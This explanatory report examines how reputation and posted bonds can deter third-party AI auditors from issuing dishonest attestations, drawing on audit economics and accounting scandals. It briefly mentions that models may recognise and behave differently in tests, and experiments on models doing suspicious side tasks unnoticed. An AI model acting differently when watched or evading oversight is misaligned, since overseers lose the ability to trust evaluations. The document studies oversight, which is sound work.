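# Reputation and Bonding as Deterrents Against Dishonest Third-Party AI Auditing

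## What third-party AI auditors attest and how an audit can be dishonest

A third-party AI auditor is a person or organisation from outside an AI company that examines the company's systems or practices and reports its findings to others. The auditee is the company being examined, whether it built an AI system or only runs one. A relying party is anyone who acts on the auditor's findings, such as a hospital choosing a model, an insurer setting a premium, a regulator, or a foreign government that wants to know whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Many organisations that do this work call themselves evaluators or assessors, but the role is the same.

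Relying parties need auditors because much of the information relevant to an AI system's safety is confidential, often for good reason. Training methods are trade secrets, and a full description of a model's safeguards would help people break them. But confidentiality also stops relying parties from checking the auditor's work, so they need a reason to believe the auditor did not lie. One possible reason is that an auditor that lies could lose its reputation or a bond, which is money it put up in advance.

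In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document pledging, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

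### What the auditor sees and what it signs

How much an auditor sees depends on the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a paper from November 2026, notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. OpenAI announced one of the more generous arrangements that same month, with four outside groups. Depending on the job, these assessors may receive several things that the public does not. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists them as saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers responsible.

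An attestation is a signed statement by an auditor that a stated claim about an AI system or developer is true. For example, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little "sabotage risk", roughly the risk that the models would act on their own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed that argument in October 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the private material behind its conclusions, including the uncut report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests, and written and spoken answers from staff. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

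METR then attested to its judgement that catastrophic sabotage risk from the two models was low, agreeing with Anthropic. It also attested that the public report accurately marks where Anthropic made cuts, a fact that only someone with both versions of the report could vouch for.

Auditors do sometimes disagree with the companies they audit. In its original review of a later Anthropic report on the risk from models automating research, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

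### The four AI Assurance Levels

An attestation can be no more reliable than the examination behind it, and examinations vary enormously. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish them. At higher levels, the auditor sees more, spends longer on the audit and accepts less without verification.

| Level | Typical examination | What the auditor takes on trust | What can still escape the auditor |
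|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, mostly through the interface that customers use, plus some internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems; gaps between paperwork and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; a partial view inside the models, staff interviews, re-runs of a sample of the company's own tests | That the sample is typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Sophisticated fraud; long-running concealment; problems outside the sample |
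| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to look anywhere | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, physical tests of the hardware | Very little, beyond well-studied cryptography | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of yet |

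Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. AAL-4 is meant for cases like a US–China agreement on AI safety, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can.

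Nobody can deliver the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, yet. The main obstacle is that an auditor can rule out deception only if it knows that nothing important is missing from what it sees, and very small acts can matter a great deal, such as an employee carrying a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. A reliable ledger of what all the company's chips were doing would help, because a hidden training run would leave a gap in the record, but this is technically hard. Auditing also faces a trade-off familiar from arms control, where the information that would convince the other side is often what a party most needs to protect. Techniques for testing a model without exposing its secrets exist, but researchers have tried them only on small models that are not in commercial use. A company can also change its systems in moments, so the checking has to be continuous. In January 2026 Brundage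 and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, in both cases only if significant investment began soon. OpenAI's new arrangement covers some of the material that an AAL-3 auditor would want, but OpenAI grants access engagement by engagement, whereas an AAL-3 auditor could look at anything.

The AAL scale mainly grades how much an auditee could hide from its auditor, and much less how much an auditor could hide from the relying party. A dishonest auditor with complete access can sign a worthless AAL-4 attestation that looks just like a good one. The scheme partly allows for this by assuming one honest auditor at AAL-3 and using several teams with no shared dependencies at AAL-4, but these measures leave open why any of the auditors would be honest.

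### Forms of dishonesty

An audit is dishonest if the auditor knows the report is false, misleading or unsupported by the work done. The crudest form of dishonesty is fabrication, where the auditor reports scores from tests it never ran or describes interviews that never took place.

An auditor can also be dishonest by claiming to have done work it skipped. A typical AAL-2 statement is that the auditor independently reproduced the company's internal tests. An auditor short of time could instead copy the numbers from the company's write-up and sign. Even if the numbers were right, the audit would be dishonest, because relying parties would wrongly believe that someone outside the company had checked them.

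An auditor can also mislead readers by leaving out findings, even if everything in the report is true. This is hard to police because auditors have legitimate reasons for omitting things. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information, and they could redact or anonymise that information. METR noted redactions explicitly only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR disclosed these terms, so it did not deceive its readers, but a less scrupulous auditor could use the same terms to justify hiding findings.

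Softening a conclusion raises a similar difficulty. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report, and the published version lists 9 and 3. METR says Anthropic fixed or answered many of the original issues (a few of the published ones were new). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later model Claude Opus 4.6, marks individual objections that METR dropped or downgraded after private correspondence. An auditor should drop objections that the developer has resolved, but an auditor that simply gave way to pressure would produce the same falling count, and a reader who cannot see the correspondence cannot tell which happened.

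An auditor can also mislead through the scope of an audit. An auditor who suspects that the trouble lies in a company's internal research models could agree to examine only the public product and truthfully report that it is fine, leaving readers with the wrong idea about the company. A narrow scope is not dishonest in itself. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had cut back its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model and had received four business days for it. NPR reported that OpenAI had agreed to five and that a voluntary standard in the field puts the time often necessary at 20 or more. A narrow scope would be dishonest if the auditor chose it to avoid a known problem and kept quiet about that.

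NPR's interviewees also said the field has no standards for what a report must include. An auditor accused of omission, softening or convenient scoping can therefore usually say it made a judgement call, which is harder to say about an invented test score.

### Incompetence and deception by the auditee

An auditor can believe every word of a report that is badly wrong. If the auditor lacks skill, its tests may fail to reveal something the model can do. Even good auditors struggle with this, since models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. The company being audited may also deceive the auditor. At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value, so a false statement can end up in the report.

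An auditee can give an auditor wrong information without either of them acting in bad faith. While METR was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic told it privately that one set of experiments, on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. If nobody had mentioned the problems, METR might well have honestly relied on the flawed result.

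These failures need different remedies. Training and accreditation address incompetence, and the deeper access of the higher assurance levels addresses deception by the auditee. The threat of a penalty may make a sloppy auditor more careful, but an auditor that sincerely believes its report is not lying, so there is no lie to deter. In practice the failures are hard to tell apart, which helps dishonest auditors, because one caught with a false report can always claim that it made a mistake or that the company tricked it. An auditor that signs without checking the claim may not know that it is false, but the audit is still dishonest under the definition because the auditor knows it did not do the work.

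### Why relying parties cannot tell, even afterwards

Economists call a service a "credence good" if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. AI audits are a fairly extreme case because much of the evidence stays private permanently. For example, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of key assumptions. Another auditor with the same access could repeat the work, but those who rely on the audit do not have that access.

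Waiting to see what happens does little to expose a dishonest auditor either, because the claims that matter most concern rare events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor attests to a 1% chance of a serious incident in the coming year when it knows the true figure is 10%. A year without an incident had a 99% chance if the auditor was truthful and a 90% chance if it was lying, so it favours honesty by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Ten such years in a row, treated as independent, would favour honesty by about 2.6 to 1.

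If an incident happens, it is much stronger evidence that the risk was higher than stated (10 to 1, on these numbers), but it does not show whether the auditor lied, made a mistake or was itself a victim. The auditor may also be able to say, perhaps correctly, that the system had changed since the audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

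### Two things a dishonest auditor could lose

Relying parties cannot inspect the auditor's work, so they might instead look at what the auditor would lose if someone exposed it as dishonest. It could lose its reputation, and clients and readers would stop trusting it and stop hiring it. It could also lose a bond, which is money it deposits before the audit and forfeits if someone proves it was dishonest. Both penalties depend on someone discovering the dishonesty. A damaged reputation takes away income the auditor hopes to earn, while a forfeited bond takes money it already has, so even a new auditor with no reputation to lose can post one.

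*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) said that auditors with "strong reputational and professional incentives for truthfulness" could help verify developers' claims, provided that they had enough information. It pointed to financial accounting, where firms prefer to engage credible auditors. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version of the argument published in *Science*, added that auditing can build trust only if people trust the auditors. It listed "reputational mechanisms" among the things that would help, alongside government and civil society backing.

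Neither paper works out how much an auditor must stand to lose, how likely exposure has to be, or whose good opinion the auditor must be protecting for reputation to be enough. The last gap matters because a harsh but accurate report could improve an auditor's reputation with the public while damaging it with the companies it audits. Brundage and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that an auditor may come to feel that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings.

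## When the loss of future work outweighs the gain from lying

When a client wants a false report, an auditor that cares only about money will weigh what the report would earn against what exposure would cost. Economists have studied this choice for decades, mostly in ordinary sellers, accountants and credit rating agencies, and a single inequality summarizes most of their findings.

### The deterrence condition

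Let G be the auditor's gain from one false report. It includes any bribe, the money saved by skipping tests, and future earnings from a client that would otherwise have left.

Against this the auditor sets its rent, which is what it earns from staying in the trade beyond what it could earn elsewhere. Revenue would be the wrong measure. An auditor that loses $5 million of fees, but whose staff walk into equally good jobs the following week, has lost very little. Call the yearly rent r. Money next year is worth less than money now, so each year of waiting multiplies it by a discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1. If the rent arrives every year from next year on, its value today is

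V = r·d + r·d² + r·d³ + … = r·d/(1 − d)

An exposed auditor may keep some of its clients, so let s be the share of V that it loses. Exposure is also uncertain. The discovery probability p is the chance that someone both finds the lie and proves it while the auditor still has something to lose. The expected loss from lying is therefore p·s·V, and honesty pays when

G ≤ p·s·V

The condition assumes that an auditor that lies without being caught keeps its full reputation, which is the assumption least favourable to honesty. *AME* (2026), a framework for markets that pay contributors to generative AI, makes the same assumption when it compares lost future revenue with the gain from cheating.

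Here is an example with invented numbers. An auditor earns a rent of $0.5 million a year and has a discount factor of 0.9, so V is $4.5 million. Exposure would cost it 80% of that, or $3.6 million. A false report would bring in $1 million. If the probability of discovery is 0.1, the expected loss is $0.36 million and lying is profitable. At a probability of 0.3, the expected loss rises to $1.08 million, which makes honesty slightly more profitable. The break-even probability is about 0.28.

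If nobody can get p above 0.1, the rent has to rise to about $1.4 million a year instead. A bond would also add to the right-hand side.

Honest auditors can also lose their reputations, since outsiders often cannot tell a lie from a mistake. If an honest auditor runs a risk q of the same loss, lying raises that risk by only p − q, and the condition becomes G ≤ (p − q)·s·V. With p at 0.3 and q at 0.05, the expected loss from lying falls to $0.9 million, so lying pays again. If honest and dishonest auditors are equally likely to be accused, the threat of accusation does not deter lying.

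### Delay, repeated lies and planned exit

If the proof takes T years longer to arrive, the auditor collects its rent in the meantime, and the expected loss shrinks to p·s·dᵀ·V. In the example with p at 0.3, a one-year delay cuts the expected loss from $1.08 million to $0.97 million, which is already too little to deter lying. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) makes the general point that reputation works imperfectly for sellers because it can reward good quality only after a lag.

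Delayed discovery also gives the auditor time to lie again, and it can lose its reputation only once. Two false reports bring in $2 million. If each has a separate 30% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one is discovered is 51%, for an expected loss of $1.84 million. Lying twice is therefore profitable on average, even though lying once is not. Four false reports bring in $4 million, which is more than the $3.6 million at stake, so they would be profitable even if discovery were certain.

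An auditor that plans to leave the trade has less to lose, because with N years of rent left, the value of its future rent falls from V to V·(1 − dᴺ). With three years left, the example auditor's future rent is worth about $1.2 million, and exposure would cost it at most $0.98 million. That is less than it would gain from lying, so it would lie even if exposure were certain and immediate.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, noticed that a known exit date weakens the deterrent even more. Buyers expect a seller to cheat in its last period, so they will pay only for the minimum quality then. The seller therefore has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A seller can still have reason to be honest if buyers know that it will leave someday but not when.

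The discount factor, d, can include the chance of an unplanned exit. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models operators who run AI systems for others and might cheat. It calculates the discount factor by multiplying the chance that the operator stays in business by a factor for the cost of capital. A 5% yearly chance of leaving and a 5% cost of capital give a d of about 0.9. If the chance of leaving were 20%, d would be 0.76, and the expected loss at p = 0.3 would drop from $1.08 million to $0.38 million.

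A firm may expect decades of work while the person leading the audit hopes to join an AI developer next spring. If that person can shape the report without colleagues noticing, the relevant value of future work, V, may be that person's rather than the firm's.

### Why honest work must pay more than it costs

The condition cannot hold if V is zero, as it is in a textbook competitive market. Klein and Leffler built their argument on this problem. In their model, sellers make a product whose quality buyers cannot judge before buying. A seller can make a cheap, low-quality version, charge the high-quality price and keep the difference for one period. After that, every buyer knows about the fraud and refuses to buy from that seller again, and the seller cannot re-enter the trade under a new name.

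Every seller cheats even under these conditions, which are very favourable to honesty. Competition has driven the price down to the cost of honest production, so honest sellers earn no rent that they would lose by cheating. Buyers can work this out, so they refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality.

The solution is a price above cost, which an honest seller collects in every period but a cheat collects for only one. Klein and Leffler show that a high enough price keeps sellers honest unless cheating lets them expand their output enormously. At an interest rate of 5%, for example, the extra output would have to exceed 20 times what an honest seller would produce. They describe the premium as "protection money" that buyers pay for quality. Two centuries earlier, Adam Smith similarly attributed the high wages of goldsmiths and jewellers to the precious metals that customers entrusted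 to them.

New sellers attracted by the premium can't undercut it in this model, because buyers treat a lower price as a sign that the seller will cheat. They compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if they are caught cheating, such as advertising or an expensive sign with the firm's name on it. The premium then only repays that investment, which serves as collateral. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, likewise finds that the premium both discourages sellers from cutting quality and repays them for building a reputation.

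A very low quote from an auditor is therefore a warning sign, and a client who always hires the lowest bidder removes the deterrent. Klein and Leffler note, however, that a seller who expects demand to grow needs a smaller premium, because it has more future business to protect. If the example auditor's rent grew by 5% a year, the break-even discovery probability would fall from 28% to 15%.

### One client against all the others

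In Klein and Leffler's model, dishonest sellers cheat the customers who pay them. In auditing, the company under audit usually pays the auditor, and a false report harms someone else. In *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) and a companion paper that year, DeAngelo studied this arrangement in accounting firms, where the client's managers choose the auditor.

Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, explain DeAngelo's reasoning. An auditor learns on the job, so later audits of the same client cost less than the first. Firms bidding for a new client therefore offer a first-year fee below cost and expect to recover the loss through surpluses on later audits. The client gains power over the auditor because it can take those surpluses away by changing auditors. But an auditor that gives in to one client risks losing its surpluses from all the others.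 DeAngelo treated the total of these surpluses as a collateral bond, and concluded that large firms with many clients would be more independent than small ones.

The deterrence condition shows how large one client can safely be. Suppose a client supplies a share k of the auditor's future rents and threatens to leave unless it gets a false report. It offers no bribe. An auditor that refuses loses k·V for certain, while one that gives in has an expected loss of p·s·V. Refusing pays when

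k ≤ p·s

The result doesn't depend on V, so a rich auditor and a poor one with the same mix of clients face the same temptation. If s is 0.8 and p is 0.3, a client can supply up to 24% of the rents before its threat outweighs everything else, and if p is 0.1, the limit is 8%. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, also treats the spread of fee income across clients as the key factor in an auditor's private incentives.

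Brundage and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. They suspect the limit may need to be higher for frontier AI because there are so few developers. But a higher limit is safe only if lies are more likely to be discovered. If fees are a fair guide to rents, deterring an auditor from lying for a client that supplies 15% of its fees requires a discovery probability of about 19%. An auditor that split its work equally among the six companies that signed the September 2026 pledge would get about 17% of its fees from each, which raises the required probability to about 21%.

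Simunic and Stein had doubts about DeAngelo's account. Nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much with experience of a client, and the theory barely explained why clients would want auditors of different quality. The evidence on prices was also mixed. If a good name earns a premium, the eight largest accounting firms of the time should have charged more for comparable work. They did not charge more across 397 US audits, but a study of 136 Australian companies did find a premium. Simunic and Stein caution that fees reflect both the price and the amount of audit work, and that large firms' lower costs could hide a premium.

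### Bribes and competition among certifiers

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, asked when a certifier would turn down a bribe. In his model, a different producer arrives each period with one item to sell. The item's quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Only the producer knows the quality, but buyers who knew it would pay that amount. The producer can pay a certifier a fee f to inspect the item and announce its quality. The inspection costs the certifier c. Only producers whose item has quality above 2f pay for certification. The others sell without a certificate at a price of f.

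The certifier can also offer to sell a false certificate of perfect quality. That would raise a poor item's price from f to 1, so its producer would pay up to 1 − f for it. But buyers discover the true quality when they use the item, and they never trust a certifier again after one false certificate. In the notation above, p and s both equal 1. An honest certifier earns an average of (1 − 2f)(f − c) per period, so if a bribe is worth its full amount to the certifier, honesty pays when

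1 − f ≤ (1 − 2f)(f − c)·d/(1 − d)

which is the deterrence condition with Strausz's quantities filled in. If inspection costs nothing, no fee satisfies it unless d is at least 0.85. A certifier below that threshold takes the bribe even though exposure is certain and costs it everything. Here d discounts from one job to the next, so it is closer to 1 for a busy certifier.

When d is close to the threshold, the fee has to be higher than a monopolist would otherwise choose. A higher fee leads more producers of decent goods to sell without a certificate, which raises the price of uncertified goods. Producers of poor goods then have less to gain from a false certificate and will pay less for one.

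Competition makes it harder for certifiers to stay honest. If d is 0.9 and inspection is free, one certifier serving the whole market can stay honest, but two that split it equally cannot, whatever fee they charge. Each has half as many future jobs to lose, while the bribe for any one job is as large as before. To stay honest, they would need a d of about 0.92. Strausz concludes that price competition tends to leave a single certifier in the market.

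Concentration also explains why an outsider may be more credible than the producers. If ten producers took turns selling and each vouched for its own goods, each would need a d of at least 0.96, because it would wait ten periods for its next sale. An outside certifier has all ten producers' future business to lose but can collect only one bribe at a time. That advantage shrinks if discovery is slow enough for the certifier to issue several false certificates first.

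Some reforms meant to protect auditors' independence can reduce what they have to lose by lying. The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 separated auditing from consulting, partly so that clients could not reward a friendly auditor with consulting work. Strausz points out that the separation also reduces the future income that keeps an auditor honest. In *Informational opacity and honest certification*, Pollrich and Wagner suggest that a certifier can instead reduce the temptation to lie by revealing less precise information, which limits the bribes it could collect. For an AI audit, that might mean reporting a pass or a fail instead of a detailed grade, though some readers would want the detail.

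Some evidence contradicts the claim that competition harms audits. *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* estimates how strongly rival firms were bidding for a company's audit, and checks the estimate against how often rivals looked up the company's regulatory filings. Stronger bidding limited increases in the current auditor's fees, as theory predicts, but companies later had to correct their accounts less often, which suggests that the audits improved. Such corrections also catch honest errors, so the improvement may come from firms working more carefully because they fear losing a client. US accounting firms also answer to a regulator, which gives them reasons to be honest beyond protecting their rents.

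### Building a reputation and spending it

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Critics blamed them for giving lax ratings to some complex financial products before the subprime mortgage crisis, and the agencies replied that lax ratings would have put their reputations at too much risk. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested that defence in a formal model.

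"Rating the Raters: Are Reputation Concerns Powerful Enough to Discipline Rating Agencies?" finds that reputation keeps a credit rating agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough.

A false report is worth more to a client if the auditor has a good reputation, because more people will believe it. The running example leaves this out because it holds G at $1 million. If G grows faster than V as the reputation improves, a purely selfish auditor does best by building trust honestly and then selling a false report. A long clean record would then be poor evidence about the next report, especially if that report is unusually valuable to the client.

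Mathis and colleagues show that, other things being equal, the three main agencies gave their top rating to a growing share of subprime mortgage securities over eight years. This fits their model, but agencies that sincerely underestimated the risk could have produced the same pattern. Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, reach a more optimistic conclusion from a different model, in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though the security's issuer pays for them. The two papers therefore disagree about what an agency stands to lose and how much it can gain by lying, more than about who pays it.

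Those quantities also change over time. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, points out that the value of a good reputation depends on current fees, the chance that the rated securities default, and competition for analysts. In a boom, fees may be high and failures rare, which raises the gain from a false rating and lowers the chance that events will expose it. An auditor that was trustworthy in a quiet market may therefore not be trustworthy in a boom.

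### Reputation with clients and with relying parties

In Klein and Leffler's model and in Shapiro's, the buyer chooses the seller, pays it and suffers if it cheats, so a cheated buyer can punish the seller by shopping elsewhere. But DeAngelo's auditor, Strausz's certifier and the rating agencies that Mathis and colleagues studied all get their money from the party they examine. Investors and consumers who feel deceived cannot fire these examiners and can only stop believing their reports.

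That can be enough if clients need people to believe the report. A developer that hires an auditor to win over hospitals gets nothing from a report that hospitals ignore, so an auditor discredited with hospitals soon loses developers too. Brundage and colleagues had this case in mind in 2020 when they wrote that firms prefer credible auditors. But if a contract or a law requires only a signature from some outside auditor, a discredited auditor's signature is as useful as any other, so its clients have no reason to leave and s is close to zero.

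*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) explains that in ordinary repeated dealings, a punishment is credible only if the punisher finds it worthwhile to carry out. Clients who benefited from a lenient audit may not find it worthwhile to punish the auditor.

Clients may send more work to a lenient auditor. An auditor has one reputation among relying parties for accuracy and another among clients for being easy or hard to deal with. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* calls this a "double reputation" in its subtitle. Clients have seen the draft findings and know which ones the auditor dropped, while relying parties see only the final report. An auditor can therefore become known as lenient among developers long before anyone outside suspects it.

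Suppose the example auditor's leniency attracts one more client, worth $0.1 million a year in rent, or $0.9 million in present value. The gain from lying rises to $1.9 million. Exposure would also put the new client's business at risk, so the expected loss becomes p × 0.8 × $5.4 million. The probability of discovery at which lying breaks even rises from 28% to 44%.

Clients can get flattering reports even if no auditor lies. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models issuers who see several ratings and disclose only the most favourable. Agencies' ratings of simple assets are similar, so issuers gain little by shopping around, but ratings of complex assets can differ a lot. The safety of a frontier AI system is complex to rate. Where developers can choose whose findings to publish, readers may see mostly the more generous of several honest assessments, and the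 auditors who produce them will get more work.

Several proposals would stop the audited company from choosing or paying its auditor. Mathis and colleagues favour a "platform-pays" model for credit ratings. For AI, Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators' funding pools, business customers and industry levies among the possible payers. They recommend more research before choosing one, because there is little evidence on how well such arrangements work. Payment by an insurer comes closest to what Klein and Leffler assumed, because an insurer that has to pay a claim after relying on its auditor's false report has good reason to hire a different auditor next time.

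## What exposure cost dishonest auditors in other industries

The deterrence condition depends heavily on s, the share of future rent that an auditor loses when exposed. The running example assumed 80%. Accounting scandals give a rough idea of the real figure. Listed companies have to disclose their auditors, so anyone can count how many clients leave an auditor after a scandal. Researchers also track the share prices of the auditor's other clients, since investors who stop trusting an auditor should pay less for companies whose accounts it signed.

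Share-price falls and counts of lost clients are both imperfect measures of what exposure cost the auditors. A fall in clients' share prices hurts the clients' owners, and the auditor loses money only if clients leave as a result. A count of lost clients gives a carmaker the same weight as a chain of corner shops. The scandals also differ in what the auditors did. In some, auditors admitted helping with a fraud, while in others nobody showed that they had done more than miss one.

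### Arthur Andersen after Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in a huge accounting fraud. On 10 January 2002 Andersen admitted that its employees had destroyed documents from the Enron audit. *Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) examined how the share prices of 284 of Andersen's other clients, all large and medium-sized US companies, responded. Over three days these clients lost about 2% of their market value, and clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, lost about 4%, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies’ market value* (2002). The average loss was $37.1 million per client, or more than $10 billion in total.

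*The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal* (Nelson, Price and Rountree, 2008) finds that two other factors together account for the extra losses of Andersen's clients: oil prices fell sharply at the same time, and Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from those of the other four large firms. These factors also account for the gap between Houston and the other offices, which had looked like the best evidence that investors were punishing the guilty office. The paper also finds little support for a reputation effect in two other Enron-related events.

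Other tests are just as mixed. Handley-Schachler and Li, in *International effects of the Andersen accounting and auditing scandals*, found no significant effect on share returns in the UK or the US, and only a short-lived fall in Australia. Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou (2006), in *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment*, found that clients' shares fell when prosecutors indicted Andersen on 14 March 2002. But investors already had reason to doubt that the firm would survive, so the fall may reflect clients' need to find a new auditor rather than doubts about Andersen's honesty.

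Client departures raise the same problem. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) cites Barton's finding that 95% of the switches away from Andersen came after the indictment. Andersen eventually lost all its audit clients, so in a sense s was 100%, but nobody can say how many of them would have left out of distrust alone.

Andersen had also survived an earlier exposure. *Did the waste management audit failures signal lower firm-wide audit quality* (2011) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused the firm of issuing false and misleading reports on the 1992–1996 accounts of the waste company Waste Management. Andersen paid a $7 million fine and accepted a permanent injunction against further violations. Skinner and Srinivasan note that the settlement was unprecedented at the time but did not threaten the firm's existence. They also cite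 evidence that Andersen was losing clients in 2000 and early 2001, before Enron's troubles became public.

### Why researchers turned to Germany

American accounting firms that sign false accounts can expect lawsuits as well as lost clients, so if they are honest, it may be because they fear the lawsuits. Lawsuits also make the share-price evidence harder to interpret. Investors who lose money on false accounts can sue the auditor, which makes a solvent auditor a kind of insurance. A scandal that drains the auditor's funds reduces the value of that insurance, even if nobody changes their opinion of the auditor's honesty. When Laventhol and Horwath, then the seventh-largest US audit firm, went bankrupt, its clients' share prices fell. Either the lost insurance or damage to the firm's reputation could explain the fall.

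In countries where shareholders rarely sue auditors, or can recover little if they do, the insurance is worth little even before a scandal. If an auditor's clients leave or their share prices fall after a scandal, distrust is a more likely reason than the loss of that insurance.

Germany long gave auditors substantial protection from shareholders' claims. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) examines the aftermath there of an accounting fraud at ComROAD, a listed company that KPMG audited. Around the main events of the scandal, shares in KPMG's other clients did 3% worse than the market would predict. The effect was larger for companies that probably had a greater need for good audits. More clients than usual also dropped KPMG that year.

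The share-price result is better evidence that reputation matters than anything from the Andersen case. The client departures are weaker evidence, because most of the companies that left were small and had recently joined the stock market, much like ComROAD. Skinner and Srinivasan point out that KPMG may have wanted to be rid of such risky clients. If so, some departures were KPMG's choice, and it lost little that it wanted to keep.

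### ChuoAoyama and the clients who stayed

The most detailed evidence comes from Japan, where litigation against auditors was almost non-existent. ChuoAoyama was one of the country's largest audit firms and the local affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). In April 2005 its former client Kanebo, a cosmetics company, revealed that it had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. Prosecutors indicted three ChuoAoyama auditors, who admitted their part in the fraud and pleaded guilty in March 2006. So at least the people who ran the audit were dishonest, though their admission surprised others in the firm.

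In May 2006 the regulator suspended most of ChuoAoyama's audit business for two months, starting in July. At the same time, PwC announced a smaller new affiliate, Aarata, which it presented as the higher-quality firm. ChuoAoyama became Misuzu. In December another client, the broker Nikko Cordial, turned out to have serious accounting irregularities, and two months later PwC announced that Misuzu would close.

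This gap between the suspension and the closure lets Skinner and Srinivasan separate clients who left a disgraced firm from clients who left a dying one. They counted listed companies by auditor in each fiscal year, which in Japan usually ends in March:

| Fiscal year ending | Main event during the year | Listed clients at the end |
|---|---|---|
| March 2005 | Kanebo dismisses ChuoAoyama and reports signs of fraud | 471 |
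| March 2006 | Kanebo reveals the full fraud; prosecutors indict the auditors | 469 |
| March 2007 | Suspension and split; closure announced near the end of the year | 362, including 52 at Aarata |
| March 2008 | Misuzu winds down | 75, including 60 at Aarata |

About a quarter of the clients left PwC's affiliates in the year of the suspension, while turnover at the other large firms stayed between 0.6% and 2.5% throughout the period. The companies that left tended to be larger and have better growth prospects, and such companies have the most reason to want credible accounts. Companies whose president or chairman was a major shareholder were more likely to stay. No partner who had signed a departing client's audit at ChuoAoyama signed that client's audit at a rival firm the next year, so clients were not simply following their audit teams.

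In the 2006 row, ChuoAoyama lost only two clients on balance, even though Kanebo had admitted a record fraud and prosecutors had searched the firm's offices and indicted its auditors. The larger loss came only after the regulator suspended the firm. The suspension may have convinced clients that the problem went beyond a few individuals. It also forced most of them to look for a temporary auditor, and a company that has already found a replacement has less reason to go back. Skinner and Srinivasan acknowledge that some clients may have switched for reasons unrelated to audit quality. The companies' own explanations don't settle this, because in the 40 filings the researchers sampled, companies gave either no reason or a standard phrase about the suspension.

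The share-price evidence here is weak. The combined abnormal return across eleven events was only –0.15%, barely distinguishable from zero. *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan* (Numata and Takeda, 2010) did find a significant fall for ChuoAoyama's clients, and a smaller one for clients of its large rivals. The news came out over two years, so it is hard to say when investors learned what.

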